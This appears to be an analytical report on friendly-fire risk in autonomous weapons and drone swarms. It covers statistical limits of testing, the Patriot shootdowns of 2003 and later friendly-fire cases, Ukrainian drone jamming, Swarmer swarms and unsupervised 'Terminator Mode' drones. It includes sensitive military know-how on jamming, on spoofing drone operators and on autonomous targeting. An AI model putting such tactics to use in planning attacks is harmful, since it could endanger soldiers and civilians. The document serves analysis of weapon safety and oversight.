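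Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because an army that flew ten such missions a day would expect to attack its own side about once every 100 days. Showing that the rate is no higher takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Adams's team completed 20 shifts in the last OFFSET exercise, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* puts the exercises about six months apart. At that pace, with one trial per shift, 3,000 trials would take 75 years. An army could test much faster than a research programme, but it would have to run about 33 trials a day to meet the Pentagon's 90-day target, all with friendly vehicles present.

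It might seem quicker to count each drone as a trial, since 30 flights of 100 drones make 3,000. But drones that share software and data also share errors. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of drones per flight and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 1, the 3,000 drone flights are worth only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they are worth about 275, for a bound of 1.1 percent.

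### Why earlier results stop applying

A bound from field trials applies only to the software version that was tested. Scaleout plans to retrain its recognition models on data from battalions in the field and send updates to whole swarms, because it expects a fixed model to get worse as camouflage and targets change. That is a good reason to update, but each new model has no test record. If testers restart the count with each version, a swarm that gets an update every month never reaches 3,000 trials. If they carry the old count forward, they assume that the update introduced no new mistakes. Rerunning old tests can catch some new mistakes, but only in situations those tests cover.

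New conditions can undo a record even when the software stays the same. The drones that fell at Fort Campbell were of a type that the team had flown in every OFFSET exercise, but never in such wind. (The researchers think wind the likeliest cause, though they could not rule out a faulty setting or failed hardware.) Suppose a swarm completes 300 clean missions by day, while a fifth of its wartime missions will take place at dusk. The trials put no limit on the failure rate at dusk, so the bound for all missions together is

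$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 100\% \approx 21\%$$

Testers can fly at dusk, but an enemy who adapts is harder to test for. A swarm might attack friendly vehicles only when a certain kind of jamming coincides with a false satellite signal, which might happen by chance on one mission in 1,000. That swarm would have about a 74 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. An enemy who discovered the weakness could create those conditions on every mission, raising the failure rate from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

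### Testing parts, proving rules and fielding in stages

Defenders of faster deployment can fairly reply that no army tests weapons only by repeating whole missions. Engineers also test the parts separately. Suppose a swarm attacks a friendly vehicle only if the IFF exchange fails, the camera mislabels the vehicle and the check against reported positions misses it. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 clean trials put the first failure rate below about 5 percent, 150 put the second below 2 percent, and 30 put the third below 10 percent. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is below

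$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. Whole missions would need 30,000 clean trials to show this, against 240 for the parts. (A careful tester would run somewhat more than 240, because each of the three bounds has its own chance of being wrong.)

The saving depends on the checks failing independently, and jamming can make them fail together. If one jammer blocks both the IFF replies and the position reports, only the camera is left, and the bound rises from 0.01 percent back to 2 percent. Component tests also miss faults in the connections between parts. Many of OFFSET's problems involved the links between robots, network and display, and some of the problems with the Navy's boats involved the connection between one company's software and another's hardware.

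For some parts of the software, formal verification can go further than tests. Engineers write a rule in mathematical form, such as that no drone attacks unless its permission is less than 30 seconds old, and prove that the software obeys it in every state it can reach. The proof covers every sequence of delayed and lost messages, while tests can try only some thousands of them. But the proof assumes that the drone's clock is right, and an enemy who spoofs the time signal may make an expired permission look fresh. The rule also has to be the right one. Engineers could have proved that the Navy's boat would never enter autonomous mode while its safety lock was on, and the June accident would still have happened, because the operator released the lock.

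Recognition is much harder to verify. Nobody can define a friendly vehicle exactly in terms of pixels, so engineers cannot prove that a drone relying on a camera will never attack one. They can prove that a classifier gives an image the same label when every pixel changes very slightly. That protects against some deliberate tricks, but not against mud, new paint or a type of vehicle missing from the training images.

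Staged fielding can supply some of the missing evidence. In the first stage, the swarm flies unarmed over an exercise full of friendly vehicles, and its software records which vehicles the swarm would have attacked. At 200 vehicles a day, the swarm examines 3,000 in 15 days without endangering anybody. In the next stage, the drones carry weapons and a person approves each attack, so every rejected target is a possible error to investigate. The army then lets the swarm attack without approval, first far from its own troops and later close to them, and caps the number of attacks at each stage.

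The 3,000 encounters would involve many of the same vehicles in the same landscape, so they might count as only a few hundred independent trials. That would support an upper bound of about 1 percent on the false-hostile rate, which is useful but well short of showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Proofs and repeated tests could give an army much stronger evidence about the stop order and the expiry of permissions before the first armed mission. Neither kind of evidence covers jamming methods that the enemy has saved for a war, and a swarm may first face these when it is already above friendly troops.

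## Friendly-fire investigations from 2003 to 2026

Exercises and tests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had exposed some of the faults that later led Patriot, an American air defence system, to shoot down two friendly jets. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that operational testing had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The Army did not correct the fault or teach its crews about it.

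Unlike a drone swarm, a Patriot battery stays on the ground with a crew, but its software labels each object it tracks and can fire without anyone's approval, as a swarm with delegated targeting would. The investigations of its mistakes are also unusually detailed.

### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot operator must authorise each launch, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

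When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left them too little time to work through an engagement themselves. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automation. He says his argument had no effect.

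By 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second was descending through about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry.

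Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The descending jet fitted the software's flight profile for such missiles and had not answered an IFF query. The profile was very broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the Army should have narrowed it to the threat from Iraq.

The battery's equipment for sending encrypted IFF queries, known as Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's equipment was not, probably because its power supply had failed. The crew had checked their switches but did not know about the failure, because the cockpit did not warn of every failure of this kind. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board also counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped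 if the power failure had shut down the whole transponder and so disabled both modes.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see what else was flying in the wider area. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But they believed a missile was coming at them, and waiting could have killed them if the software had been right.

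The summary does not name the battery's mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile. The decision was therefore probably not delegated to the system but made by a person, based on a label that software had supplied.

The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the route home, which planners had drawn up without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were. The American announcement was narrower. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Nobody had been charged or disciplined.

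### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the jet, mistook the radar for part of an enemy missile site, and fired a missile at it. Nobody died. *Machine Failing* says the pilot destroyed the battery, whereas Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a strike on a radar.

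In the Tornado case, software made the fatal identification first, and a person then made the same one. The F-16 pilot was correctly warned that a radar had locked on, but drew the wrong conclusion. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that crews feared flying near the radars. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the battery's mode, the state of IFF or how much time the pilot had, so it offers no basis for blaming Patriot's automatic mode.

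The reporter Robert Riggs was with the battery and at first thought Iraqi mortars had hit it. In an account quoted by the AI Incident Database, Riggs said the battery operators' screens had sometimes shown ballistic missiles that did not exist.

### The F/A-18

A false missile track of this kind led to the third incident. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

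After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. On 2 April the software reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the report to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars close to one another could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

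Two batteries reported the missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Two reports are normally better evidence than one, but if the radars were interfering with each other, both reports may have come from the same fault.

The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Readying a launcher gave the system permission to fire. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found nothing and homed in on White's jet instead. If so, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the software was tracking a nonexistent missile rather than his aircraft.

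An official summary quoted by NBC News suggests instead that the command centre staff meant to fire, since it states that they "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. Automatic mode turned a precaution into an attack if Hawley is right, but if the summary is right, automatic mode carried out what people had already decided to do.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, concluding that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, so this largely took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. More than 20 months passed before the military released its report (Ricks,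 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### Hawley on training and trust

In 2004 the general who ran the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached Hawley, who led the laboratory's study of what had gone wrong.

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. After 1991 the Army had cut their training and put less experienced people at the controls. It drilled crews in fixed procedures and judged them on how well they followed those procedures, so they had little practice at doubting the system. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require of its operators.

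Hawley's 1992 paper is evidence that somebody foresaw the problem, even if he could be accused of finding what he had been predicting for years. He recalls a specialist from the Army's investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

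He was also unsure that any training would be enough, and called it unreasonable to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system. But he did not want to abolish automatic mode, because a crew that had to approve every shot could not cope with a large salvo of missiles.

### Automation, or integration and training

The Defense Science Board's report put two failings ahead of Patriot's autonomy. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, radar planes and warships also shared much less information than commanders assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. SpaceNews read the report as saying that Patriot had too much autonomy.

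*Machine Failing* traces the deaths back to the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon had held a contract to modernise it since 1985, and soldiers could try each version only when it was nearly finished, by which time it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design. On this argument, better crews would not have helped much in 2003, because the crews had too little time and information to overrule the system.

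Asking which single change would have saved each aircraft is one way to weigh these explanations. The Tornado column draws on the British board's findings, while the F/A-18 column is inferred from the public accounts.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working transponder on the jet | Yes | Perhaps not, since the software was tracking a false missile |
| A person must approve each launch | Probably not, since the crew appears to have approved it | Yes if the officer only meant to prepare; no if the officer meant to fire |
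| Narrower criteria for hostile missiles | Probably | Unclear |
| A full picture of friendly flights | Probably | Perhaps, if it had shown no missile where the radars reported one |
| Crews trained to look for false alarms | Perhaps, if they had delayed firing | Perhaps, since there was time to abort |

The Tornado deaths are poor evidence against automatic firing, because requiring approval would probably have changed nothing. The crew needed information that did not come from the software, such as a list of friendly flights. The F/A-18 shootdown is better evidence, at least on Hawley's account, because the software fired in response to an order that was not meant as an order to fire. Command reliability failed there at the second step, interpretation.

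Poor training and automation also partly overlap as explanations. If Hawley is right that even good training cannot make people dependable supervisors, an army that fields an automatic weapon and relies on training to control the risk has made a mistake about automation too. For a swarm, the safer lesson is to fund independent sources of identification before adding another human approval step.

### USS *Gettysburg*

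The captain of the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake in the early hours of 22 December 2024, deciding to fire two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The two people aboard the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet. Nobody died. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, adds that the ship targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

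The crew took the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a new shift was taking over at the time, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead had a fault. The ship's IFF system was also malfunctioning, so the jets appeared on its screens as "unknown". Earlier that evening, the data link that shares the positions of friendly forces had been down for about three hours.

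The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty did not know that IFF had failed. The drone in the earlier example makes the same mistake when it does not notice jamming.

Navy investigators blamed the captain most. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available on the ship. They also found that the crew relied too much on information from the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises a lack of joint training. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise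 to two days.

Software played a part. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that *Gettysburg* and many other warships use. The published findings support the conclusion that faulty equipment gave a poorly prepared crew a false picture and that the captain acted on it. They do not suggest that Aegis launched a missile by itself.

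The attempt to stop the attack also went badly. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for halting the engagement gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. By then *Gettysburg* had fired only two missiles. A swarm that started an attack every three seconds would have started nearly 100 attacks in that time.

### Kuwait and Hormuz

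Much less information is public about the two cases from 2026. On the morning of 2 March, early in the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many took to mean missile batteries on the ground.

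Later reports suggested that a fighter shot down the jets. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the initial findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired on them. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites separate reporting of the same account and suggests that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* says the damage to one jet is consistent with a missile from behind, but notes that neither government had confirmed what shot the jets down.

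*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying into Kuwait to attack an American base. They had an obvious reason to claim credit. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, a person almost certainly chose to do so, and none of these accounts contains a finding that automation contributed.

On 4 December 2026, another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command's statement two days later was the first public American explanation. The statement followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces in the area.

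The statement did not identify the aircraft responsible. A US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16, but Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had directly hit the jet. The investigation is still under way, so it is too early to say whether this was a failure of automation.

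### An enemy taken for a friend

The defenders of Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, may have made the opposite error and mistaken an enemy drone for a friendly one. On 28 January 2024, the enemy drone flew in low while an American drone was returning. The defenders did not try to shoot down the enemy drone, which killed three soldiers and wounded dozens. Officials suggested to Baldor and Madhani the next day that the two drones had been confused, but they spoke anonymously and called this explanation preliminary, so it is not an established cause.

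If that account is right, holding fire at Tower 22 led to three deaths, as many as Patriot's two wrong launches caused in 2003. A count of friendly-fire deaths would leave out the soldiers killed at Tower 22. An army that judged its swarms only by that count would favour software that seldom attacks anything.

### Comparing machines with people

People kill their own side often enough that a machine could improve on them without being perfect. In *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment counted 35 friendly-fire deaths among the 146 Americans killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent. It also argued that the long-quoted rate of 2 percent for earlier wars was too low.

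The 24 percent reflects the weakness of the Iraqi army as well as the mistakes of American soldiers. Iraqi forces killed 111 of the 146. If they had killed ten times as many and Americans had made the same mistakes, friendly fire would have caused about 3 percent of the deaths. The friendly-fire share of deaths therefore cannot show whether people or machines identify targets better.

A rate per engagement avoids this problem because it divides wrongful attacks by all attacks. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly jets, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or 3 of 12, but it counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

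Even 18 percent says as much about the traffic overhead as about Patriot. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the war, against nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to stop. Patriot engaged all nine, so *h* in the earlier formula, the probability of correctly declaring an enemy hostile, is 1. Treating each flight as one friendly object gives

$$\frac{2}{9} = \frac{41{,}000}{9} \times \frac{a}{1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{2}{41{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

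Patriot thus had a very low false-hostile rate, attacking about one in 20,500 friendly flights, but nearly a fifth of its attacks were still on friends. With the same accuracy and equal numbers of friends and enemies, about 0.005 percent of its attacks would have been on friends.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only two events, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about one flight in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Some flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The rules also changed after the Tornado was shot down, so the two events happened under different conditions.

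No comparable figure exists for the crews who made the other mistakes. Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, but not how many targets the ships fired at or how many friendly aircraft they correctly left alone. A fair test would give people and software the same mix of friends and enemies, the same time to decide and the same IFF faults, and would count both the friends they attacked and the enemies they missed. Patriot's figure cannot replace such a test for a drone swarm because it comes mostly from aircraft in flight, many with working transponders, whereas a swarm hunting tanks would have to recognise vehicles and soldiers that may have none.

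## Drones lost to their own side in Ukraine

Many drones over the front line in Ukraine carry no transponder, and soldiers may have only seconds to decide whether the one overhead is theirs. Both armies lose drones to their own troops, mostly because those troops jam the radio links. A person pilots nearly all of these drones, so the losses are poor evidence of how often software would mistake a friend for an enemy. They are more relevant to command, because a swarm that depends on radio can lose contact with its operator when its own side jams the link.

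### Jamming everything overhead

A jammer drowns out a range of frequencies, whoever is using them. Business Insider reporter Sinéad Baker interviewed Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator whose unit had recently suffered from Ukrainian jamming. Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drone uses the same frequencies as Russia's Zala, so a crew that jams a Zala also jams any Shark nearby.

Zhluktenko said that infantrymen who cannot tell Ukrainian drones from Russian ones sometimes panic and jam every frequency they can. By his 2025 estimate, more than 60 drones may be flying over a single mile of front. If half of them are Ukrainian, a soldier who jams the whole mile cuts as many friendly links as enemy ones. Jamming may still make sense for the soldier, who could die if a Russian drone attacks, while the loss of a Ukrainian drone falls on another unit. A second operator told Baker that confused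 soldiers sometimes try to shoot down every drone they see.

Russian troops have had the same trouble. Defense Mirror, in an undated article that relies on Russian sources, describes tank soldiers who used an anti-drone rifle (a hand-held jammer) against their own artillery's drones returning from a mission. Russian units also lost contact with drones four to five kilometres behind the front. They suspected their own jammers because they doubted that Ukrainian ones could reach that far. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a hill between the pilot and the drone can also break the link.

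A friendly jammer, like an enemy's, can trigger the lost-link behaviour of a whole swarm at once. An army that tests its swarm only against expected enemy jamming will miss this, so it should also test with its own jammers switched on.

Russia also shot down one of its own drones because it could no longer control it. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) recounts that the drone, a large stealthy S-70, had flown uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory in early October 2024. Russian forces presumably knew whose drone it was, so this was a failure of command and not friendly fire. The reason they lost control is not publicly known. Shooting down uncontrolled drones is much less feasible with fifty small ones than with one large one.

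### The claim about half of Russia's drones

Ukrainian News Agency's *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* reports a mid-2024 estimate that Russian electronic warfare (EW), which includes jamming, disables about 50 percent of Russian drones. The agency took the figure from Forbes, which had quoted Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian drones, as saying he had come across it the day before. The agency does not say who counted the drones, over what period, or where Bendett found the figure.

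According to the article's headline, every second drone falls, but Bendett's remark is that about half come under the influence of friendly jamming before they reach Ukrainian positions. That could include drones that lose their picture for a few seconds and fly on. It also matters whether "half" refers to launches or losses. If an army launches 100 drones and loses 60, 30 of them to its own jammers, friendly jamming has caused half of the losses but stopped only 30 percent of the drones launched.

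Bendett also repeated a Russian volunteer's story about a pilot who launched 30 to 40 drones a day without a hit. Even if Russian jammers had stopped half of them, 15 to 20 a day would have got through, so friendly jamming alone cannot explain the record. Bendett blamed poor training, weak tactics and bad coordination with intelligence units. He estimated that Ukrainian pilots hit their targets 20 to 50 percent of the time. The agency's account includes no data for that estimate either.

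The 50 percent figure is therefore one analyst's second-hand report. It suggests that Russia was losing many drones to its own jammers in mid-2024, but it is old and too weak to use in a calculation. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that small attack drones mostly used two radio bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz, but had spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. A jammer that covered most friendly drones in 2023 may now miss many of them.

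Other figures are easy to confuse with this one. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* quotes a Russian anti-drone commander who said that only 10 of every 100 Ukrainian drones reach their targets, which he attributed to high ground and Russian jamming. His unit's job is to stop those drones, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and he could hardly know how many of the other 90 were lost to Ukrainian jammers. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, as reporting that significantly more long-range Russian drones were lost to jamming in October and November 2024. The jammers were Ukrainian, so the rise doesn't measure losses to friendly jamming.

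Soldiers on both sides report that their armies jam their own drones, and their accounts are good evidence because they have little to gain by admitting it. But these accounts cannot establish how often it happens. That would require a record of every launch and the cause of every loss, and a pilot whose screen goes blank usually cannot tell whose jammer was responsible.

The available numbers probably err in both directions. Pilots may blame friendly jammers for crashes they caused themselves. Ukrainian media have a reason to repeat stories of Russian incompetence, and companies that sell jam-resistant drones benefit when buyers think jamming is widespread. Commanders on both sides have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, especially fatal ones.

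### Interceptors and unfamiliar aircraft

Ukrainian interceptor drones have also shot down Ukrainian aircraft. 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, head of Ukraine's Center for Radio Technologies, who explains that interceptor pilots have very little time to identify what they see. He says they also make the opposite mistake of letting an unfamiliar Russian drone fly home because they think it might be a Ukrainian intelligence drone worth up to $300,000. He gives no count of either error.

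The pilots' hesitation can be sound judgement. Suppose that bringing down a Russian drone is worth $100,000 to Ukraine, counting the harm it would have done, and that the friendly drone costs $300,000. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is Russian, an attack makes sense only when

$$p \times 100{,}000 > (1-p) \times 300{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.75$$

A pilot who is only 60 percent sure that a drone is Russian should not attack it. If the Russian drone were directing artillery at an occupied trench, destroying it would be worth far more, and the pilot should attack on weaker evidence. An army that automates interception has to choose these values in advance, and they will not suit every flight.

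The time to check whose drone is approaching is also shrinking. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile air-defence teams from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Six seconds is too short for a team to ask a neighbouring unit whose aircraft it is, which it could do in a minute.

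Ukraine has responded with more automation. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95 percent of the interception process and has worked against Shaheds in combat. That figure measures how much of the work is automated, and a system could automate nearly all of the flying without getting any better at telling friendly drones from enemy ones. A Shahed on its way to a city is also one of the easier drones to identify. The unfamiliar aircraft in Beskrestnov's example is harder, because even a good pilot with a clear picture may not know who owns it.

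### Maps, corridors and cables

Zhluktenko told Baker that Ukrainian units try to coordinate their flights so that they do not jam one another's drones. The table lists the main ways to coordinate flights or make a drone less vulnerable to jamming. Its assessments are inferred from how each method works, since nobody has published a comparison of losses with and without these methods.

| Remedy | Effect on identification | Effect on command | Main weakness |
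|---|---|---|---|
| Shared map of flights and jammers | A drone that matches a listed flight is probably friendly | A jamming crew can see whose links it would cut | Secret flights are missing, and positions go out of date |
| Reserved corridor and time slot | Troops give a drone inside it the benefit of the doubt | Jammers stay off while it passes | A late drone loses its protection; an enemy drone may gain it |
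| Fibre-optic control | The pilot keeps a steady picture of the target, but the drone has no radio signal that others could recognise | Orders get through jamming, including an order to stop | The cable can snag or break |
| Software that completes the attack | None, if it only follows what the pilot marked | Jamming cannot stop the attack, and nor can the pilot once the link fails | A mistake in the last seconds is final |

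Ukrainian units already share battlefield information on a digital map called Delta, but such a map can help only with flights that somebody enters. Intelligence services are among the least likely to disclose where their drones are, and they fly the expensive aircraft that Beskrestnov's interceptor pilots worry about hitting.

A corridor can be set up with a single message. For example, a reconnaissance crew might write in a group chat that a Shark will cross a village at 14:10 and ask neighbouring units not to jam until 14:20. If everyone reads the message, the Shark is safe from both their jammers and their interceptors. But a frightened soldier in a trench may have a jammer and no access to the chat. And if a Russian reads the chat, a Zala could cross at 14:12, while the units are not jamming.

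A fibre-optic cable removes the need for such agreements about jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands out and the video back, and Molloy notes that this link is physically immune to jamming. According to Defense Mirror's sources, Russian soldiers had earlier tried a cruder tether, tying fishing line or nylon thread to their drones so that they could reel them in if the enemy took over the navigation.

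The cable also protects against false orders. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that for a time impersonated Russian operators and told their drones to reconnect. The drones disconnected from their real operators, failed to reconnect, and fell. Some Russian drones turn back whenever they lose their signal, and the same unit has switched its jammer on and off to keep such drones circling until they ran out of fuel.

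When a drone gives off no radio signal, soldiers nearby lose a clue to where it is heading. One of Molloy's interviewees explained that troops used to tune a portable receiver to a drone's analogue video, and a soldier who saw his own trench on the screen knew the drone was heading towards him. Digital links that hop between frequencies have made this much harder, and fibre-optic cable makes it impossible.

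Fibre-optic control suits a swarm badly because each drone needs its own cable, and cables could tangle when drones cross paths to swap targets. The drones would also have to coordinate through the ground station, so the army would lose much of the benefit of distributed control. Software that needs no link is the more obvious choice for a large group, so jamming, including friendly jamming, gives armies a reason to delegate more decisions to the drones. But operators can't recall a drone that is unaffected by jamming because it no longer receives orders.

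### Swarmer's small swarms

Ukraine uses real swarms in combat, though they are small. The best-known run on software from the company Swarmer. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* draws on a Wall Street Journal report and says most missions use three drones, while some have used as many as eight and tests have reached 25. One officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times in a year.

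*Drone Swarms Go to War* describes a typical group as one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that can each carry up to 25 small bombs. Three people run it: an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets the search zone, watches video from the reconnaissance drone with possible targets marked, orders each strike and can abort the mission. The drones choose their own routes and avoid one another. They decide which bomber attacks and when, based on each bomber's distance from the target, battery and remaining bombs, and they continue until they recognise that the target is destroyed.

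The operator approves the targets, so the system has a human in the loop. If an approved target is a friendly truck, the operator made the first mistake. The software can then make it worse, because two bombers with up to 50 bombs between them will keep attacking the truck until the software classifies it as destroyed. A human pilot might also attack twice, but would look at the truck again before each drop.

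An abort order may also arrive late. The system can limit the operator to one transmission a minute to give the enemy less to jam. An operator who notices the mistake at a random moment then waits an average of 30 seconds to send an order. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time, and 1,200 metres in the worst case. Accepting this delay to make the link harder to attack seems reasonable far behind enemy lines but unwise beside friendly infantry.

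In early missions, the drones overloaded their network by sending one another too much information. SAN does not report how much traffic there was or how Swarmer dealt with it. Swarmer says its software can manage up to 690 drones. If each of them sent one message to every other, the network would have to carry about 475,000 messages, compared with 6 for a group of three. Drones in a swarm that large would have to message only a few neighbours or summarise what they send, and success with three drones is little evidence that this would work.

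In February 2026, Swarmer stated that its technology had first entered combat in April 2024 and had since completed more than 100,000 combat missions. If 100,000 missions had passed without an attack on friendly forces, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of such attacks below 0.003 percent. But the statement does not give the number of mistakes or separate swarms from single drones. It also appears in the company's description of itself, which is meant to impress customers and investors.

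### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In 2024 a Ukrainian company sent out ten drones with no human approval of their targets. Its co-owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, disclosed the test to New Scientist in June 2026 at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called "Terminator Mode". Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* says they first flew towards the battlefield, then the software took over and searched for targets inside a defined area. From then on they had no link to an operator and sent no video.

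Nobody watched the attack. Pilots later flew other drones over the area, and the company concluded from those flights that the ten drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. The later flights could show bodies and a wreck, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused them, because artillery and other drones were also killing people there. They also could not show what the ten drones attacked and missed. Even if the company is right, the ten drones hit only three known targets, including the truck, and it is unclear what the rest did.

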